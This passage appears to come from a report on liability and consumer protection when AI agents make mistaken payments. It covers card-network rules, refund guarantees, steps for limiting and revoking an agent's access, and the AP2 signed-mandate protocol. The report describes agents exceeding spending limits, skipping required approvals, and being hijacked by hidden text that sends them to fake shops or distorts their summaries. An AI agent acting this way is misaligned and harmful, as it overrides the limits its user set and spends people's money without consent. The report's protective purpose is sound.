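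Neither Visa nor Mastercard seems to have a separate category for an agent's mistake. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, found no agent-specific code in Mastercard's May 2026 chargeback guide. But Visa has had rules for agents since April 18, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

Chargeflow reports that rule 4.1.23.10 in the October edition of Visa's rules makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholders had made the payment themselves. Another rule requires the provider to buy only within the limits the cardholder set. Visa can remove a provider from its program, but that doesn't repay the cardholder. The section on agents has no dispute procedure of its own.

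Visa's rule resembles Wells Fargo's Section 15 but affects customers less directly, because Visa writes its rules for the financial institutions in its system. A customer's rights still depend on the law and the agreement with the card issuer. Visa can't remove the federal $50 cap on a customer's liability for unauthorized credit card purchases. But an issuer could cite the rule when it rejects a complaint that an agent spent too much.

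Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says Visa has confirmed that its zero-liability promise covers purchases by agents. The promise could protect someone whose card a thief gave to an agent, which would be consistent with the rule that cardholders are responsible for agents they chose themselves. Chargeflow notes that Visa hasn't explained how an issuer should apply the rule to a particular case.

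The table shows who usually pays, according to Chargeflow, if the issuer accepts the customer's complaint. If the issuer rejects it, or the merchant successfully contests the chargeback, the cardholder usually pays.

| Customer's complaint | How the agent paid | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't authorize this" | Registered agent with a network token | Card issuer |
| "I didn't authorize this" | Card number entered at checkout | Merchant |
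| "The item, quantity or price is wrong" | Either | Merchant, unless it shows that the order matched its listing and the customer's instructions |

A merchant that takes an ordinary card number can shift fraud losses to the issuer if the shopper completes a 3D Secure check, but agents often can't complete one. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, writes that the closest existing exemption covers corporate purchasing rather than consumers' shopping agents.

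Suppose the agent ignores a $500 limit and buys a $4,000 workstation. If the seller sent what it advertised, the customer has a weak claim that the goods were not as described. TinyFish points out that customers may make this claim anyway, because it is the closest dispute category to disliking what the agent picked. A merchant that never saw the customer's instructions would have trouble proving that the order matched them, and could lose the money even though it did nothing wrong.

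The card networks don't make the AI company pay in any of these situations, and Visa and Mastercard don't normally cover the losses themselves. Under its Wallet terms, OpenAI won't fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, Chargeflow reports. TinyFish writes that large merchants can shift the risk to the AI company by contract, but small ones usually can't.

### Guarantees and insurance

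American Express has more freedom to offer a guarantee because it issues many of its own cards as well as running the network. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges when a purchase differs from what the cardholder approved.

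The cardholder needs an eligible US credit card and must first try to return the purchase if possible. The agent must also have sent American Express the instructions the cardholder confirmed. The $4,000 workstation should qualify if those instructions included the $500 limit. A request for the "best" laptop might not, because American Express may refuse claims based on subjective instructions. American Express says it will offer this protection in the future but gives no start date.

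Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, offers refunds of up to $500 per transaction for some agent purchases, which can include double charges and charges made after the customer disconnected the agent. Link doesn't cover purchases where the agent picked the wrong product, and tells customers to take those up with the company behind the agent.

OpenAI tries to prevent mistaken purchases through ChatGPT Wallet rather than pay for them. The user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that customers keep their card's existing protections for "eligible disputes". But a customer who approved a purchase this way will have trouble arguing that the agent acted alone.

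Some insurers cover businesses against failures of their AI. The startup Armilla began offering such a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies pay the business, and no policy seems to be widely available for a bank customer whose agent pays the wrong person.

### Who should bear the loss?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. When an agent misreads a bill or follows instructions in hidden text, the AI company is usually in that position, because it can improve the model, add a confirmation step or refuse a risky payment. It has less reason to take these steps if a $4,000 mistake costs it no more than $240.

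The AI company can fairly reply that customers and banks can also prevent losses. Customers write the instructions, and a bank can delay a large payment to an unfamiliar account. If the AI company always paid, both would have less reason to be careful. Deciding whose failure caused a particular loss could also cost more than $4,000.

Another approach is to place the loss on whoever can spread it among many people. Suppose one customer in 4,200 loses money through an agent each year, as in the earlier illustration, and each loses $4,000. Covering them all would cost about 95 cents per customer a year. Most people would hardly notice that, while losing $4,000 could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

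People who know they will get their money back may give vaguer instructions, or blame the agent for a purchase they regret. If banks covered the losses, customers who don't use agents would help pay for those who do. An AI company could instead include the cost in its subscription price, so that only its subscribers would pay. Making customers bear the first $50 of any loss would discourage some carelessness, and the AI company's record of what the customer asked for would help expose false claims.

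The banks can argue that customers choose to use an agent, benefit from it and decide how much money it can reach. Someone who gives software access to all their savings to save a few minutes on bills has taken a risk that other customers haven't. The best answer is that customers can't choose well without information. AI companies don't publish how often their agents lose customers' money, and customers can't see text that is hidden in an email but readable by the agent.

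The case for making the AI company pay most of the loss, and the customer a small part, is strongest when the agent clearly misreads an instruction or is hijacked. Congress did something similar in 1978 when it made banks cover most losses from stolen debit cards, which gave them a reason to look for suspicious transactions. Such a rule would be much harder to apply when a customer asked for the "best" laptop and disliked the result, because nobody could easily show that the agent had made a mistake.

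## How can a customer limit an agent's authority and prove it was withdrawn?

A customer can limit the damage an agent does mainly by controlling what it can access. A spending limit works better when the bank or card issuer enforces it, because the agent may misread or ignore a limit typed into its app.

### Before giving an agent access

The customer should first check whether the bank allows outside agents. Wells Fargo does, but JPMorgan and Citi don't. Wells Fargo's May agreement allowed the bank to suspend the online access of a customer who broke any of its terms, and the bank didn't have to restore that access. Other banks may well have similar clauses. Checking the rules helps a customer avoid getting locked out, but it doesn't prevent the agent's mistakes.

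An agent that only needs information should get a limited connection through the bank instead of the customer's password. If the connection is read-only, the agent can't pay the wrong person, and a thief who steals the token can't move money with it but could still read the customer's data. Wells Fargo makes the connected company solely responsible for keeping that data secure, and accepts no liability if someone breaks into the company's systems. A criminal who knows a customer's recent transactions can pose as the bank more convincingly on the phone, so it makes sense to share only the accounts the agent needs.

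If the agent has to make payments, the customer can give it a separate account with a small balance. With $300 in the account, an attempt to send $4,000 should fail. The customer should also turn off overdraft coverage and automatic transfers from savings, or the bank may cover the difference. This limits the loss from a mistake or theft to the $300 plus any money the customer adds later.

The separate account also needs a separate login. At Wells Fargo, one username can give access to all of a customer's linked accounts, including joint ones, so an agent with the password could reach the savings account too. The bank lets customers remove an account from online access, but then they can't use it online either. Opening the small account at another bank is usually simpler.

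A credit card is often the better choice for shopping because a mistaken purchase doesn't take money from a checking account, and the customer can dispute goods that never arrive. But an agent that overspends could use up the credit limit, and the customer may owe all of it. Some issuers offer virtual card numbers with their own spending limits, and these limits apply even if the agent ignores its instructions.

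The customer should also require approval for each payment, preferably in the bank's app. Rupawalla's tests showed that agents don't always wait for approval, but an agent can't skip a request that the bank sends to the customer's phone. Wells Fargo listed approvals in its app among the newer security features in its November update, but didn't specify in its notice which payments need them.

Approval prevents a bad payment only if the customer notices the problem. Comparing the recipient's account number with an old bill is safer than relying on the agent's summary, because hidden text that misleads the agent can also distort the summary.

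Finally, the customer should set alerts for every transaction. An alert can give the customer time to reverse a payment, though it doesn't stop one. Under the May agreement, for example, a Wells Fargo customer could cancel a personal international wire within 30 minutes and get a full refund, including fees. This right applies whether or not the wire was authorized, so it could help a customer whose agent made a mistake. The customer would need to read the alert in time to cancel within those 30 minutes.

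Alerts should go to a phone the agent can't control, because an agent with access to the customer's email could archive them. Customers still need to read their statements, because alerts may not arrive. Wells Fargo, for example, sends push notifications only to devices on which the customer often uses its app, and it accepts no liability for late or missing alerts.

### How to withdraw access

If an agent is making bad payments, the customer should call the bank first, since the customer usually bears the losses until the bank has notice. When there is no emergency, the following order makes it easier to collect proof:

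1. In the agent's app, cancel scheduled tasks, disconnect the bank account and remove any stored cards. Save the confirmation before deleting the app, because the record may disappear with it.
2. At the bank, end the connection with the AI company or data aggregator.
3. Change the bank password on a device the agent can't control, and sign out of all other sessions. If the agent could read email, change that password as well.
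4. Look through the bank account for scheduled payments, new payees and changed contact details.
5. Tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission, and ask for a dated reply.

Each step leaves gaps that the others help to close. Disconnecting in the app works if the AI company carries out the order, but it doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the password. Ending the connection at the bank disables the token but leaves the password working. Changing the password locks out both the agent and the thief, but payments the agent has already scheduled may still go out, and a company with the account and routing numbers may still be able to take money by direct debit.

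The message to the bank should name the AI company, the agent and the accounts. It should state that transfers by the company or its agent are no longer authorized as of a given date and time, wording that closely follows Regulation E. It should also ask the bank to block the agent and cancel any payments the agent has scheduled. Customers who phone first can note the time, the employee's name and any reference number, then repeat the request through the bank's secure messages.

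The bank's reply is particularly useful because it shows when the bank learned that the agent had lost permission, which usually decides who bears a later loss. A screenshot or email from the AI company showing when the customer withdrew the permission is also particularly useful, because Wells Fargo can ask for evidence of this. A screenshot that shows the account, the date and the word "disconnected" or "removed" is better than one of an empty menu.

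The customer should keep both records somewhere the agent can't edit them. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally gives customers a year to sue, so it is sensible to keep them for at least a year after the last payment the agent could have made. The records won't help the customer recover money the agent sent while it still had permission.

### How a signed permission works

Even with these precautions, the bank can't see what the customer told the agent to do. Several companies are trying to solve this by attaching the customer's permission to the payment. One example is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that Google launched in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards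 for signing in without passwords, is now developing AP2 further.

AP2 relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls the signed permissions "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

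AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the customer won't be there to approve the purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent tells the customer what it thinks they want and drafts the two mandates.
2. A separate screen shows the drafts to the customer, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. Ordinary fixed code must run this screen, not an AI model, so that a confused or hijacked agent can't change what the customer sees.
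3. The screen's software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as is practical.
4. When the price drops, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs the order. The agent then signs a final version of each mandate for that order.
5. The company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet or the customer's bank, checks the payment against the customer's limits. If it passes, the company issues a token for the purchase.
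6. The shop checks that the order matches the items the customer allowed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the customer is there at checkout, they approve the final order themselves and the agent doesn't need to sign for them.

The limits can be precise. In one of AP2's examples, the customer allows a red or a blue pair of shoes, plus one pair of socks. An order with both pairs of shoes fails the check, and so does one without the socks. In another example, the customer allows one specific sneaker from one shop, and the permission expires after an hour. The customer can also limit the budget and choose which cards the agent may use.

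The card issuer approves or declines the payment as usual. It may receive a signal that an agent took part, and it can ask the customer for extra verification. But AP2 requires the issuer to check the mandate only if it also supplies the card details or has another role that includes this duty. A bank could therefore approve an agent's purchase without seeing the customer's limits.

### What the signed record can prove

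The signed record could settle many disputes that a bank's own records can't. If a customer approved a $200 limit and the agent spent $2,000, the mandate would show the $200 limit. Investigators can also check that the order and receipts match the mandates, so a shop couldn't replace the original order without being detected.

A short expiry time would also help with revocation. If a permission lasted for an hour on Monday, the customer wouldn't need a screenshot to prove it had ended by Wednesday. A customer who changes their mind within that hour is less well protected, because the core AP2 specification doesn't describe how to cancel a mandate early.

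The record has other weaknesses. AP2 lets an AI company that the other parties trust sign with its own key instead of the customer's. The signature then proves only what the company reported, and a customer who disputes it has much weaker evidence. The same company may also run both the agent and the approval screen, in which case shops and payment companies would depend on it to keep the two separate.

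AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep the records, how a customer can get them or how to use them to resolve a dispute. A bank could accept that an agent broke a signed limit and still argue that the customer must pay. Customers would do well to save their own copies of the mandates and receipts.

### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa and Mastercard have focused more on identifying agents. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, an agent pays with a token. Visa also has a protocol under which approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell them from other automated visitors. Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly registers agents and gives them tokens. A shop could use these schemes, which show who is paying, together with AP2, which is mainly about what the customer allowed.

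Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in late October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But agents still made few purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that payments between businesses looked more promising. On November 22, Visa announced a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026).

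Visa is also preparing shops and their payment companies to accept agents. On November 18 it started the second phase of its Agentic Ready program in Asia-Pacific with more than 50 partners, including DBS, Maybank, UOB and Mizuho Bank. They will test how to recognize trusted agents and handle their purchases, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026). These banks joined to help shops accept agents' payments, which doesn't necessarily mean that their own cardholders can use agents. Visa plans a similar expansion in Europe, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026). It is less clear which US banks take part.

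Mastercard announced in September 2025 that it would open Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by that year's holidays, with Citi and U.S. Bank customers among the first. Citi's later ban on agent logins doesn't conflict with this, because these agents pay by card. Mastercard doesn't seem to have published how many purchases agents make this way.

### Which mistakes the schemes would stop

The table shows how each approach would deal with common failures, assuming that everyone carries out the required checks.

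| What goes wrong | Signed permission, as in AP2 | Identifying the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends $4,000 despite a $500 limit | Stops it, if the limit is in the mandate | Doesn't stop it, unless the token has its own limit |
| The agent buys the wrong $480 laptop | Stops it only if the customer specified the model | Doesn't stop it |
| Hidden text sends the agent to a fake shop | Stops it if the customer listed the allowed shops | May not stop it, because the agent is genuine |
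| A thief copies an unused permission | Stops the thief, unless they also have the agent's key | Helps if the thief uses an unapproved agent |
| The agent logs in with the customer's password and sends a transfer | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

A spending limit doesn't prevent wrong purchases that are within budget, and these could be common. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test in which 22 AI models tried 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV or a laptop. The models had to find out what the customer needed and buy nothing if no product fit. They failed 42.8 percent of attempts. The best models passed 82.2 percent and the worst 28.9 percent. Not every failure was a bad purchase, because an attempt could also fail if the model hadn't asked enough questions to justify its choice.

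A more detailed permission would prevent more of these mistakes but leave less for the agent to do. For example, a customer who signs a permission for one exact laptop has already done most of the shopping. Some wishes are also hard to turn into limits that software can check. AP2's documentation includes a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. A shop can easily check the number of tickets and the price, but "near" is a matter of opinion unless the customer lists the acceptable seats.

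The protocol also depends partly on agents following its rules. An agent must not use the same permission for a second order unless the first has failed. If the agent broke this rule and ordered the shoes from two shops, a customer who had agreed to spend less than $100 could pay almost $200. The company that issues the tokens could prevent this by recording which permissions the agent has already used.

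None of these schemes helps when an agent logs in with the customer's password. The bank's website doesn't require a mandate, so nothing in these schemes stops the agent from sending $4,000 to the wrong landlord. AP2's first version was designed for payments such as card purchases, with bank transfers planned for later. Until banks require signed permission for transfers, customers who share their passwords have to rely on keeping balances small, using approvals in the bank's app and notifying the bank quickly.
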